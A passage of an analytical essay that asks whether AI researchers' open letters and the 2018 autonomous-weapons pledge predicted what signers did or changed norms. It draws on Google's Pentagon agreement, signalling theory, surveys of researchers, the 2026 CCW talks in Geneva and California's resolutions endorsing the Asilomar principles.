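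Within three months, Google refused to help build one weapon system and agreed to provide general tools for almost any lawful military purpose. This policy is coherent and fits a narrow reading of the pledge. It also resembles what a company might do to avoid the worst publicity while keeping the larger customer.

### What the agreement cost Google

More than 580 Google employees signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse classified work. They included over 20 directors and vice presidents, as well as senior DeepMind researchers. About a third of the signers asked to remain anonymous for fear of retaliation. The signers argued that rejecting all classified work was the only way to be sure that Google would not be associated with harms such as autonomous weapons. This went well beyond the pledge, which does not forbid classified work such as translating intercepted messages. The organisers publicly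 rallied support by citing Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage that Google let lapse after staff protests in 2018.

Fortune (2026) reported that Google still signed the deal on the day the organisers sent the letter, and that management later told staff it "proudly" did this kind of work. Current and former employees told Fortune that workers had lost much of their influence over the company's policies. Google did lose at least one researcher, whose account is the most detailed record of someone trying to make signers act on their pledge.

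In August 2026, Hassabis became chairman of DeepMind and Google's chief scientist, while a deputy took over most of his former duties, according to Wallstreetcn's *Jeff Dean 27年Google生涯落幕*. The change does not look like a punishment. The outlet presented it as part of a wider reorganisation while Google was losing senior researchers and had fallen behind its competitors. Hassabis and DeepMind both remain on the pledge's list.

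### Jeff Dean cites an old letter

By 2026, Jeff Dean, who also signed the pledge as an individual, was Google's chief scientist and a co-leader of Gemini, so he had helped create the technology that the Pentagon wanted.

In February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic a deadline to drop its limits on military use of its models. Telecomlive's *Google AI scientist Jeff Dean may have just agreed with what Anthropic* reported that within hours, Dean posted on X that he opposed autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, and shared an open letter from seven years earlier. The letter's age suggests that it was the 2018 pledge. If so, Dean used his old signature to explain his current position, which the other prominent signers in these cases apparently did not do.

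Dean went further in March, when he co-signed an amicus brief (an outsider's argument to a court) supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. This took some courage, since he was a senior employee of Google, which was seeking its own agreement with the Pentagon. But the brief concerned another company's contract, and deciding what to do about Google's was a harder test for him.

Alex Turner, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, tried to persuade him to stop it. Turner's *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) describes resistance or silence from most of the influential people he approached. He thought Google would not care if 100 ordinary engineers resigned, but might listen to a few people it could not easily replace. He and some friends collected about 250 signatures from colleagues in a day or two on a petition to Dean, hoping to show Dean that he had support.

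Turner believes that Dean did not use his influence to prevent the agreement. He may be wrong, since he could not know everything Dean said in private. When Turner first published his essay, he pointed out that Dean was still at Google "despite his pledge".

That criticism depends on a demanding reading of the pledge. Dean had not promised to resign if his employer sold a general-purpose model to the military, and the agreement did not prove that anyone was using Gemini in an autonomous weapon. But as a co-leader of Gemini, he was more closely involved than most employees, and he cannot easily say that his work had nothing to do with how Google sold it.

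*Google chief scientist Jeff Dean leaves after 27 years* (Ramesh, 2026) reported that Dean left in August to start Discovery Loop, a company that automates scientific and engineering experiments. Turner added a note to his essay crediting Dean with honouring the pledge, but acknowledged that no public information linked Dean's departure to the Pentagon. Three other senior scientists left with Dean, and Google's parent company agreed to invest in the new business and supply it with computing power. This looks more like someone leaving to found a start-up than a protest. Dean's conduct after leaving may fit the pledge, but it is weak evidence that the pledge made him leave.

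### Turner's appeals to other signers

Turner also sent Hassabis a 25-page proposal for Google's agreement, with contract language and oversight methods. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff. Turner says that military and surveillance lawyers had praised the proposal, but that it received no real attention before Google signed. Hassabis, a signer, therefore had at least one alternative to consider, though the episode doesn't show whether the Pentagon would have accepted it. Turner decided that he could not stay and resigned, a larger visible sacrifice than any made by the signers he was trying to influence.

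He had less success outside the company. At a conference in Paris in February, he asked Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had both signed the pledge, to speak out against unrestricted military use of AI. Bengio's office declined without giving a reason. Russell said on stage that the Pentagon's pressure on Anthropic was an "extortion racket", and the organisation he heads promised to poll its members on a public statement. According to Turner, it never held the poll or issued a statement.

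This is one disappointed man's account. Russell has campaigned against autonomous weapons for more than a decade, so it would be unfair to conclude from one missing statement that he no longer cared. Neither he nor Bengio broke the pledge, because they had promised to stay out of certain weapons, not to speak up whenever a company might help build one. Many people would still expect such prominent opponents of these weapons to do what Turner asked.

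Geoffrey Hinton, who signed the 2017 founders' letter, had already criticised Google in 2025 for reversing its position on military AI. He had left the company two years earlier, so he could speak more freely than Dean. His criticism was consistent with the letter, though Turner does not report that Hinton cited it.

Clearpath Robotics and its co-founder Ryan Gariepy both signed the 2018 pledge, which avoids one of the ambiguities in Musk's case. If Clearpath entered a contest like the Pentagon's, it could not argue that only its co-founder had made a promise. Musk could also have added SpaceX to the list of organisations that signed in 2018.

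### Why these cases are a poor sample

Journalists and a colleague did most to hold these signers to their word. The Future of Life Institute had published the names beside the text, so anyone could compare a signer's work with the pledge years later. The institute's list doesn't mention the drone contest or Google's agreement, and none of these cases led to a public penalty under the pledge. They did lead to criticism, staff unrest and Turner's resignation.

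The cases of Musk, Hassabis and Dean are weak evidence about the thousands of other people who signed, because most of them have never had the chance to compete for a $100 million weapons prize or influence a Pentagon contract. If a professor has kept the pledge for eight years but never received a military offer, we can't tell much about whether the pledge would have led them to refuse one.

The known cases also overrepresent conflict, because the press is more likely to cover a famous person who appears to break a promise than an engineer who quietly turns down a job at an arms manufacturer. Even Google's withdrawal from the drone contest stayed out of the news for more than two months, and became public only because people familiar with it talked to Bloomberg and reporters saw internal records. Other signers may have refused similar work without anyone finding out.

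## Did signing show what a signer would do?

A signature on any of the five statements is weak evidence of what the signer would do later. Signers gave up nothing by signing, so people who meant to ignore the text could sign as easily as people who meant to follow it. Companies that signed the 2018 pledge had something to lose if they broke it publicly, but how much depended on who was watching and what they could gain by breaking it.

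### How much a signature can reveal

A company knows whether it intends to stay out of autonomous weapons, but its customers and recruits have to guess from what it says and does. Economists and biologists call this a signalling problem. A statement helps customers and recruits only if sincere companies are more likely to make it than insincere ones.

Suppose 200 AI companies consider signing the pledge. Half are sincere, and the other half would build autonomous weapons if somebody offered them enough money. If 90 of the sincere companies and 80 of the insincere ones sign, 90 of the 170 signers are sincere, so a signature should raise a customer's estimate that a company is sincere from 50% to only about 53%. If 10 of the insincere companies sign instead of 80, 90 of the 100 signers are sincere, and a signature should raise her estimate to 90%.

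The general rule is Bayes' theorem. If *p* is the probability that a company is sincere before anyone knows whether it signed, *a* is the share of sincere companies that sign and *b* is the share of insincere ones that sign, then:

probability that a signer is sincere = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

The ratio of sincere companies' signing rate to insincere companies' signing rate matters more than the size of either rate. Even if only 20% of sincere companies sign, and 2% of insincere ones do, a signature raises the estimated probability that a company is sincere from 50% to 91%.

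A missing signature can be informative too. In the first example, 10 sincere and 20 insincere companies refuse to sign, so a company that refuses has only a one in three chance of being sincere. The customer learns more from its refusal than from a signature. Rosenstock (2023) points out in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* that the meaning of a signal depends on the messages people did not send as well as the one they did. But a missing signature is informative only if most companies sign. The Future of Life Institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019) counted only 244 organisations among the pledge's signers. Many other AI companies may never have considered signing, so their absence from the list means little.

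Game theorists call a statement cheap talk if making it doesn't in itself leave the speaker worse off. Such a statement can still be useful if nobody gains by lying. In an example from Rosenstock, one person sees how a coin landed and sends a message to another, who has to guess the result. If both win a reward when the guess is right, the first person gains by telling the truth.

Signatures on the autonomous weapons pledge were least reliable as a guide to conduct for the signers whose conduct mattered most, such as AI companies. A company had more reason to pretend than a primary school teacher did, because a good reputation helps it hire researchers, many of whom oppose these weapons. The teacher had little to gain by lying, but was never likely to build such weapons.

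### Four kinds of costly signal

A signal is more credible if sending it burdens an insincere sender more than a sincere one. For example, a ten-year guarantee costs a carmaker much more if its cars are unreliable, so buyers can treat the guarantee as some evidence of reliability.

In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), Quek sorts the costs of signaling by when the sender incurs them and whether they depend on what the sender does next. Scholars of international relations had mostly worked with two kinds, tying hands and sunk costs, which the political scientist James Fearon described in 1997. Quek added installment costs and reducible costs. In 2023, CSET, a Georgetown University research centre on security and technology, applied all four to AI.

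| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Does the cost depend on keeping one's word? | CSET's examples in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, only a sender who backs down pays | Public commitments to test AI models |
| Sunk costs | At once | No | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later | No | Sustained verification of AI systems |
| Reducible costs | At once | Yes, a sender who follows through recovers some or all of the cost | Investments in more interpretable AI models |

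The money a state spends on building a military base abroad is a sunk cost, and the money it will spend on running the base is an installment cost. Quek's example of a reducible cost is the packing done by someone who threatens to move out after a quarrel. Packing makes the threat more believable because it makes moving out easier, and it is wasted only if the person stays.

Quek tested the four kinds on 1,707 American adults, whom he recruited online in December 2017. They all read that country X had threatened to go to war if country Z did not withdraw from a disputed territory. Each participant then read about one kind of cost, set at 0 (free), 2 (low) or 10 (high), and rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 to 6. These were the average ratings:

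| Kind of signal | Free | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Sunk costs | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Installment costs | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

High costs made the threat more believable than a free one for every kind of cost except installment costs, where the difference could easily be due to chance. Low costs made it more believable only if they were reducible. The other three kinds may not have helped at low levels because a half-hearted effort suggests the sender is not very determined.

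In the sunk-cost experiment, 54% of participants who read about a threat that cost nothing to make found it credible. Talk that costs nothing therefore seems to persuade a fair number of people, whether or not it should.

The ratings are less useful for comparing one kind of cost with another. In all four free threats, X bears no cost whatever it does, yet their ratings range from 3.11 to 4.45, so the wording must have affected people's answers a good deal. The participants were also judging a threat of war between imaginary countries, and they might judge a company's promise to stay out of a business differently. Quek measured what people believed, which may not match what senders of costly signals do.

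### Where the five statements fit

Signing any of the five statements took only a web form and a few minutes, so it involved no significant sunk cost. There were no installment costs either, because signers owed no later fees or annual reports, and they put down nothing that they could recover by keeping their word. The remaining category is tying hands, where CSET lists public commitments.

The pledge was the best indication of what a signer would do, because others could accuse signers who violated it of breaking their word. The two weapons letters may have constrained their signers a little, since building autonomous weapons afterwards would look hypocritical. Most of the Asilomar principles are too vague to do even that, and the January 2015 letter didn't constrain its signers at all.

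A company that signs the pledge may have to turn down valuable military contracts, but it loses that revenue only if it keeps its promise. A company that plans to break the promise expects to take the contracts, so their value does not discourage it from signing. If anything, the contracts make the promise harder to believe, because they are a reason to break it.

### What Musk's $10 million showed

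A donation is stronger evidence of commitment than a signature. Musk announced his $10 million gift to FLI in January 2015, shortly after signing the first letter. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) reported that FLI chose 37 research teams that July from nearly 300 applicants and planned to award them about $7 million. Some teams wanted to build AI systems that learn people's preferences by observing them, and one wanted to make systems explain their decisions. The Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* reported that $1.5 million was for a research centre run by Oxford and Cambridge. Another $136,000, about 2% of the total, was for a study of how to keep AI weapons under meaningful human control.

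Unlike a signature, Musk's $10 million gift would cost him money, but when he announced it, it was still a promise to pay and not yet a sunk cost. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that added $1,186,000 to the first round, wrote that Musk's contribution to that round was capped at $6 million and that FLI had to spend it evenly over three years. That made much of it closer to an installment cost. In July 2018 FLI awarded another $2 million of his money to ten projects (Conn, 2018, *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust*). These grants ranged from $78,289 to $276,000, and one of them, for $100,000, went to Stefano Ermon, who had signed the Asilomar principles. The tax filings in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* show that FLI received between $2.1 million and $3.3 million a year from all donors from 2015 to 2018, so it did not receive the $10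 million in one payment.

A pledge is weaker evidence of commitment than a payment because donors can stop paying. Musk gave OpenAI roughly $38 million, far less than the $1 billion he had initially pledged, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. His gift to FLI therefore became better evidence of his commitment as the money arrived.

Elon Musk's donation was mainly evidence that he cared about research on keeping AI beneficial, which the signers of the January 2015 letter had recommended. It showed little about whether his companies would stay out of autonomous weapons. The donation was a modest sacrifice for a billionaire and brought him good publicity, which a less sincere donor might also have wanted. Still, he did far more for the letter's cause than someone who only signed it.

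The letter may have been a signal to Musk. He said at the time that leading AI researchers were calling AI safety important and that he agreed with them, and FLI credited this widespread agreement with moving him to fund the programme. If FLI is right, Musk learned something from signatures that were free to give, and then spent millions of dollars. But he learned what researchers believed, not how they would behave, and he was already worried enough to sign the letter himself.

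The grants also gave researchers a reason to exaggerate their interest in safety. When Open Philanthropy reviewed the programme after a year and a half, FLI reported that the grants had led to 43 peer-reviewed papers and that grantees had organised or taken part in 87 workshops. The reviewers thought several projects were promising, but they had become more concerned that some applicants would describe their work as relevant to safety and then do what they would have done anyway. Applying for a grant, like signing a letter, is weak evidence of commitment if uncommitted people would do it too.

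### What signers meant by signing

A signature that requires nothing of the signer often does not show even what the signer thinks. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) called many of the Asilomar principles "almost self-evidently desirable". The last principle on FLI's *AI Principles* page is that people should develop superintelligence only in the service of widely shared ethical ideals and for the benefit of all humanity. The easier a principle is to accept, the less a signature distinguishes one signer from another, and even someone planning to develop superintelligence for their own benefit would be unlikely to object to this one in public.

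People also agreed with the same sentence for different reasons. Dan Weld, who signed although the principle on future AI capabilities bothered him, told the Future of Life Institute that he was much more worried about a terrorist using an AI system to kill people than about a system suddenly deciding to do so by itself. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, endorsed the principle because he thought safety researchers should assume that AI will become as capable as possible and prepare for that. The two men would probably support different research, though their signatures alone might suggest otherwise.

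The most direct evidence about motives concerns FLI's 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in AI training. Struckman and Kupiec emailed 143 of its early signers for *Why They're Worried* (2023). They received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people, including professors and company heads.

Almost none of the signers who discussed their reasons had signed with much hope of a pause. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, said he "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought that both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, and one anonymous signer had not read the whole letter. Benjamin Rosman, who runs a robotics laboratory in South Africa, said that people don't agree with everything in such a document, but weigh it up and sign if the overall sentiment matches their own.

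Their reasons for signing also varied. Some wanted regulators or the public to pay attention. Peter Reiner, a professor at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter could help companies justify being cautious, since a company that slows down alone may fall behind its competitors. These are sensible reasons to sign a letter even if one partly disagrees with it, so it is hard to infer a signer's views from the text.

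The study was a paper for an MIT course, and its sample was small and not random. Struckman and Kupiec contacted extra signers from MIT because they expected them to reply. Signers with mixed feelings may also have been more eager to explain themselves than those who simply agreed. Still, the study shows that some well-informed experts signed for reasons quite different from the letter's main request.

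Rosman's approach works for a letter of requests, because a signer can support a campaign without supporting each demand, but it does not work for the 2018 pledge. Someone who signed the pledge to draw attention to autonomous weapons, without thinking about their own work, still made the promise. If many people signed it this way, their signatures are better evidence that they opposed the weapons than that they had decided what to do if an employer asked them to build one.

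### What researchers said they would do

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) asked machine-learning researchers who had published at two leading conferences what they would do about work they opposed. Of the 3,030 researchers contacted, 524 (17%) completed at least part of the survey in September and October 2019. Among those who opposed others' work on lethal autonomous weapons, 75% said they would avoid it themselves, but only 42% said they would resign or threaten to resign if their own organisation took it up.

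These answers fit the researchers' views on Google's decision to let its Project Maven contract lapse, which 59% supported and 9% opposed. A company that hired from this group in 2019 had good reason to expect trouble if it started building autonomous weapons.

The answers are still weak evidence of what the same people would do. Someone can say "I would resign" in a survey without risking the salary, and sometimes the visa, that they could lose by resigning. The survey's wording also grouped resigning with threatening to resign, which is much easier, particularly for someone who expects the employer to give in. An engineer might also persuade herself that her project is not really an autonomous weapon, a doubt that the survey question did not raise.

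The sample may also have skewed the results. Respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work at universities, and professors are less likely than company engineers to face this choice. Respondents also had less influential publication records on average, although the researchers saw no sign of serious bias overall.

The survey is now seven years old. In 2026, more than 580 Google employees signed a letter against classified military work, but only one resignation over the resulting agreement became widely known. The comparison is imperfect because Google was selling general-purpose models and some people may have left quietly, but it suggests that far fewer people resign over military work than say they would.

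The survey also cannot show whether signing the pledge made a difference, because the researchers did not compare signers with non-signers. Measuring that would require following signers and similar non-signers for several years and recording who accepted weapons work when it was offered. Even then, any difference might exist because the signers were more opposed to weapons from the start.

### Can reputation make a signature costly?

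The best reply to all this is that signers have a lot to lose by breaking a public promise, even though making one is easy. If DeepMind built an autonomous weapon, journalists could mention its signature in their headlines, and some researchers might refuse to work there. Political scientists call such losses audience costs, because the people who heard the promise impose them. The prospect of these losses could deter insincere companies from signing, which would make signatures more informative. It could also make an insincere company keep its promise after signing, so that its signature would be a better guide to its behaviour than to its motives.

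Signing a pledge shows little about what a company will do unless its audience costs, meaning what it would lose if people learned it had broken the pledge, are large. Suppose a company could make $20 million from a secret weapons project, with a one in four chance of being exposed. If it keeps the money either way, exposure would have to cost it more than $80 million in lost customers and staff before it could expect to lose money by breaking the pledge. For an unknown company, or one whose customers are mostly armies, exposure might cost almost nothing. The prominent signers who later took part in military AI deals or contests have lost little so far.

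Rosenstock doubts that statements alone can signal ethical intent. In her view, an explicit commitment to behave ethically does so only if the people who make such commitments reliably behave that way. A company's signature next year is therefore stronger evidence of its intent if earlier signers kept their word, and weaker if they broke it and prospered. One company's breach can damage the credibility of others that had no part in it.

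She also describes a dilemma in designing a better signal. A company can send an easy one without changing what it does, but a demanding one may make it uncompetitive. The solution is a signal that is demanding only for insincere companies. For example, a company could add a clause to every sales contract banning use in autonomous weapons. It would give up little if it never wanted that business, and a good deal if it did.

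*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) gives further reasons for doubt. It considers how the United States could reassure its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. Public commitments are its standard example of "tying hands", and it identifies two problems with them that also apply to companies.

The first is called the power shift problem. A penalty that deters a signer from breaking its word today may be too small once the signer has much more to gain. A robotics start-up that signed the pledge in 2018 may have expected to make no money from autonomous weapons. If an army offers it several hundred million dollars ten years later, it may accept a week of bad press. An insincere company could also sign early, enjoy the goodwill and wait for a large enough offer.

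The second is the type shift problem, which arises when a signer's intentions change after signing. Governments and companies can replace their leaders, leaders can change their minds, and companies can also get new owners. Suppose 90% of the companies that signed were sincere, but a quarter of those have changed their minds by the time an army makes an offer. Only about 68% of the signers would then refuse it, assuming none of the insincere ones has become sincere.

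Patell and Guest are more hopeful about cases in which the audience is unsure what the sender wants. A rival that is only slightly inclined to attack may need only a little reassurance. A recruit with two equally good job offers could sensibly chothe company that signed the pledge, even if signing raises the chance that the company is sincere only from 50% to 53%, but she would be unwise to accept a much lower salary on that basis.

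They also discuss a stronger option called a foreclosure guarantee, an action that makes breaking the commitment very difficult or impossible. A company could come close to one by giving an independent trust a permanent legal right to block any sale of its software for autonomous weapons. The company's customers would then have less need to know whether it was sincere, because a new chief executive who wanted to make such a sale would need the trust's consent.

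## Did the statements change norms and laws?

The five statements probably helped make AI safety a respectable research subject, and they gave campaigners against autonomous weapons the support of well-known experts. But no binding law or treaty clearly resulted from any of them. In November 2026 states could have started negotiating a treaty like the one proposed in the 2015 weapons letter. Most wanted to, but Russia and the United States did not, and the talks ended in a much vaguer agreement.

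### How norms spread, and how to tell what spread them

The political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink gave the best-known account of how norms spread among states in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998). A few advocates, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, try to persuade governments that some practice is wrong. If enough governments agree, the norm reaches a tipping point, after which others adopt it quickly, partly because they want the respect of their peers. Eventually officials and soldiers take the norm for granted and follow it out of habit.

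Finnemore and Sikkink put a norm's tipping point at roughly a third of all states, but they added that some states are critical because the norm can't achieve its purpose without them. About 60 states supported a ban on landmines by May 1997. France and Britain, which both made landmines, began supporting it in the middle of that year, and more than 120 states signed a treaty in December. The signature of a country that had never made or used landmines added to the count but changed little in practice.

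AI researchers who sign a letter can also be norm entrepreneurs. But it is hard to show that a letter made a difference, because people tend to write letters about issues that are already gaining attention.

If a foreign minister calls for a ban on autonomous weapons a month after researchers publish a letter, the letter may have persuaded her, but she may also have decided a year earlier or read the same reports as the signers. A speech in which she cited the letter, or repeated an unusual phrase that first appeared in it, would be better evidence of the letter's influence. Interviews or minutes showing that her ministry had opposed a ban until the letter came out would be better still.

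### The weapons letters and the early UN talks

The weapons letters did not start the UN process, which was already under way. In November 2013, 20 months before the first letter, the CCW's members agreed to discuss autonomous weapons. They agreed to set up the Group of Governmental Experts eight months before the founders' letter of August 2017. Belfield traces the roots of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots to at least 2004. Human Rights Watch called for a ban in 2012, and Christof Heyns, a UN human rights expert, recommended a moratorium in early 2013.

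The statements might still have influenced what states did later. In November 2019 the CCW's members endorsed 11 non-binding guiding principles on autonomous weapons. The experts had agreed on most of them in August 2018, six weeks after the pledge launched. One principle is that humans must keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to a machine.

The guiding principle resembles the pledge, whose signers wrote that the decision to kill should "never be delegated to a machine", but the principle demands less. If a commander switches on a gun that selects whom to shoot, and the army holds the commander responsible for every death, the army arguably satisfies the principle, even though the signers wanted people to make that selection. The resemblance is also poor evidence that the pledge influenced the principle, since Heyns and others had been writing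 about accountability for years.

Supporters of a treaty also took the issue to the UN General Assembly, where no single state has a veto. In December 2023 the Assembly voted by 152 to 4, with 11 abstentions, for a resolution that stressed the urgency of the problem and asked the Secretary-General for a report. A year later it voted by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold consultations in New York. The United States voted for both resolutions while opposing a treaty, so a vote in favour did not necessarily mean that a state accepted a ban. In late 2025 the United States joined Russia in voting against the next resolution.

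### More support for a weaker text

Meanwhile, the expert group in Geneva was drafting a text. In 2023 the CCW's members had asked it to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the result would be a treaty. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) describes how the Dutch chair presented a "rolling text" and revised it from session to session. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the text was a good enough basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 countries agreed.

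As support grew, the text became weaker. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and some other states insisted on changes to widely supported provisions before the group adopted its final report in September 2026. The changes narrowed the scope from all international law to international humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict, and removed references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

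Several of these deletions affected the signers' main concerns. The pledge covers development as well as use, and its signers objected to autonomous weapons partly on moral grounds. AI researchers also know more than most diplomats about whether a system is predictable or explainable. If the two governments had been listening to the researchers, they would probably have kept these passages.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

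The CCW's Review Conference opened on 16 November 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as a deadline for progress towards a treaty, and seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed starting negotiations, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

By the middle of the week, Stop Killer Robots had published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. That is just over half of the UN's 193 members and well above Finnemore and Sikkink's threshold of one third. When FLI launched the pledge in July 2018, it listed 26 countries that had endorsed a call for a ban, a narrower position than supporting a binding instrument. The list later grew to 30. Supporting negotiations is also easier than giving up a weapon, so the count of 98 overstates how far the norm had spread. Russia and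 the United States, whose support is critical by any standard, were not among the supporters.

Russia delayed the conference on the first day by objecting to its agenda. The United States then proposed spending five years on optional guidelines, NPR reported. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) tracks the wording as the treaty's supporters made concessions.

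| Time | Proposed wording | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 | States would start work on a treaty |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" | States would start work on a treaty of an unfamiliar kind |
| Friday night | "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" | Some of the rules would be optional |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | The instrument might not be binding at all |
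| Saturday, final text | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | States would not commit themselves to negotiating or to prohibiting anything |

Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" because its delegation had no instructions to accept any negotiations. The wording matters because states that agree to negotiate a protocol accept a treaty as the goal, while states that "elaborate" an instrument can work on it until 2028 and then decide to make it a set of guidelines. A later CCW meeting would have to agree by consensus to turn the instrument into a binding protocol, so either Russia or the United States could block it again.

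Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, was more positive, calling the mandate a significant step forward in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The new mandate does go slightly further than the one from 2023, because states will now work on an instrument and not just on elements of one. Løvold is not entirely neutral, since he publishes with Lex International, a group whose founder criticised the outcome, but he is right that nothing in the agreement obliges a state to accept any rule.

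Max Tegmark of FLI complained that states had found it sufficient "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year", ABC News reported. The complaint is fair, though it applies more to the CCW than to the letters. Every CCW member has a veto, so the least willing state decides the outcome, and signatures from AI researchers, however many, were unlikely to change Russia's position. The 98 states could still agree on a treaty outside the CCW. It would bind only those that joined, but it might make other governments more reluctant to use the weapons openly.

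### How much did the researchers' activism matter?

Belfield makes the most detailed case that AI researchers made a difference. He argues that they played key roles in persuading arms control groups to take up the issue of autonomous weapons, in establishing the UN process and in its later work. He bases this on open letters, but also on researchers' private talks with diplomats and their help with a widely shared online video about killer drones. In April 2018, 50 researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university, over its work with an arms company, and KAIST soon said that it would not work on autonomous weapons.

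This broader claim fits the order of events better. In October 2013, a month before the CCW decided to start talks, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control published a call for a ban from about 270 computing experts. The roboticist Noel Sharkey and three other academics had founded the committee in 2009. Researchers could therefore have influenced the CCW's decision, although the letters of 2015 and 2017 came too late to do so.

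Belfield explains AI researchers' influence by describing them as an epistemic community, a network of experts who share beliefs and policy goals and whose knowledge governments recognise. Nuclear scientists and strategists were one such community before the 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles. These experts are more persuasive when an issue is new and uncertain, and when they can reach decision-makers early, have respected data, and are more united than their opponents. Belfield thought in 2020 that AI researchers had most of these advantages.

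He also warned that nobody could measure the harm autonomous weapons would do to civilians until armies used them, and he expected researchers to lose influence as positions hardened and the issue became more political. The Geneva conference fits that prediction well. By then the dispute was about whether powerful states would accept binding limits, and technical expertise could do little to settle it.

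Belfield shows that researchers were active and had access to diplomats, but he does not identify a government that changed its position because of them. He interviewed activists and diplomats anonymously, so readers cannot check what they told him. He also worked at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which had publicised several of the statements. The UN and the International Committee of the Red Cross also pushed for bans and restrictions, and renewed their joint appeal three years after first making it (Keaten 2026, *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*). The Red Cross has worked on the laws of war since the nineteenth century and did not depend on AI researchers for access to diplomats.

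The evidence that researchers changed norms is stronger inside companies, where they could withhold their labor. Belfield cites a small survey of British technology workers in which 16% of those in AI had left a company over products they considered potentially harmful to society, compared with 5% of all technology workers. He wrote that activism had "temporarily paused, and perhaps lastingly complicated" the relationship between the US military and technology firms. Google dropped its ban on weapons work in 2025, which suggests the effect there was temporary.

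The signers of the January 2015 letter also wanted to change a norm, so that AI researchers would treat safety as part of their job. Belfield lists many organisations that appeared over the next few years, including Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI in August 2016 and, a month later, the Partnership on AI, which grew to over 90 companies and non-profits. He believes activism in 2015 helped set the terms of the debate about safe and beneficial AI.

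The letter plausibly contributed to the founding of these organisations, but both may have had a common cause. Russell co-wrote the research document attached to the letter, and he could well have founded his centre without it. Musk's grants probably did more than the signatures to get research started, but the letter could make AI safety a safer career choice for young researchers. A doctoral student who wanted to work on the subject in 2016 could show a sceptical supervisor that Hinton, Bengio, LeCun and all three founders of DeepMind had endorsed such research.

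### California's resolutions

The California legislature formally endorsed the Asilomar principles within two years. Open States' *ACR 215* (2018) records that State Assembly members introduced a resolution supporting the principles in April 2018. The Assembly adopted it in June, the state Senate followed by 39 votes to 0 on 30 August, and the state filed it on 7 September. FLI's influence is clear because the resolution is about its principles.

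The resolution expressed the legislature's support for the 23 principles as "guiding values" for AI development and public policy, but it did not legally require anyone to follow them. A concurrent resolution like this one records the opinion of both houses and does not need the governor's signature.

California's Assembly Bill 302, which the governor signed in October 2023, shows how a binding law differs from these statements. It required the state's technology department to list all high-risk automated decision systems in state agencies by 1 September 2024. If the list was late, it would be clear that the department was responsible.

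In June 2023 Assembly member Josh Hoover introduced ACR 96, a nearly identical endorsement of the Asilomar principles. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023) noted that the principles were not legally binding and listed no organisations registered in support or opposition. The committee approved the resolution 10 to 0, and the full Assembly approved it 74 to 0 on 14 August. On 23 August the Senate sent it to its Judiciary Committee, where it stayed. CalMatters' *ACR 96* (2023) lists it as failed, and LegiScan's *Legislative Research* as dead.

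AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, mistakenly lists ACR 96 as enacted on 30 November 2024, probably because the legislative session ended that day.

No senator voted on ACR 96, so its failure does not show that senators rejected the principles. They may have seen little need for it. On the day it went to the Judiciary Committee, the state filed LegiScan's *Senate Concurrent Resolution No. 17* (2023), which affirmed the White House's "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights". That resolution also committed the legislature to examining and implementing the blueprint's principles, which went further than anything the legislature had said about the Asilomar principles. Such resolutions are common and cover almost any subject, and the 2019 resolution numbered ACR 96 recognised the International Day of Yoga.

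ACR 96 also shows how a list of signatures can gain authority as others repeat it. It lists 1,797 researchers and 3,923 "leaders in government, industry, and academia" as signers, which adds up to 5,720, the total on FLI's counter. But anyone could fill in FLI's form, and ACR 96 described every signer who was not an AI researcher as a leader.

Another resolution from 2023, AJR 6, copied FLI's wording more closely but achieved less, never getting past its first committee. CalMatters' *AJR 6* (2023) describes a proposal to urge the federal government to halt the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The resolution cites the "widely endorsed Asilomar AI Principles", a phrase FLI had used a few weeks earlier in its own letter calling for a pause. This is clear evidence that the letter influenced the resolution.

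### Asilomar and the OECD principles

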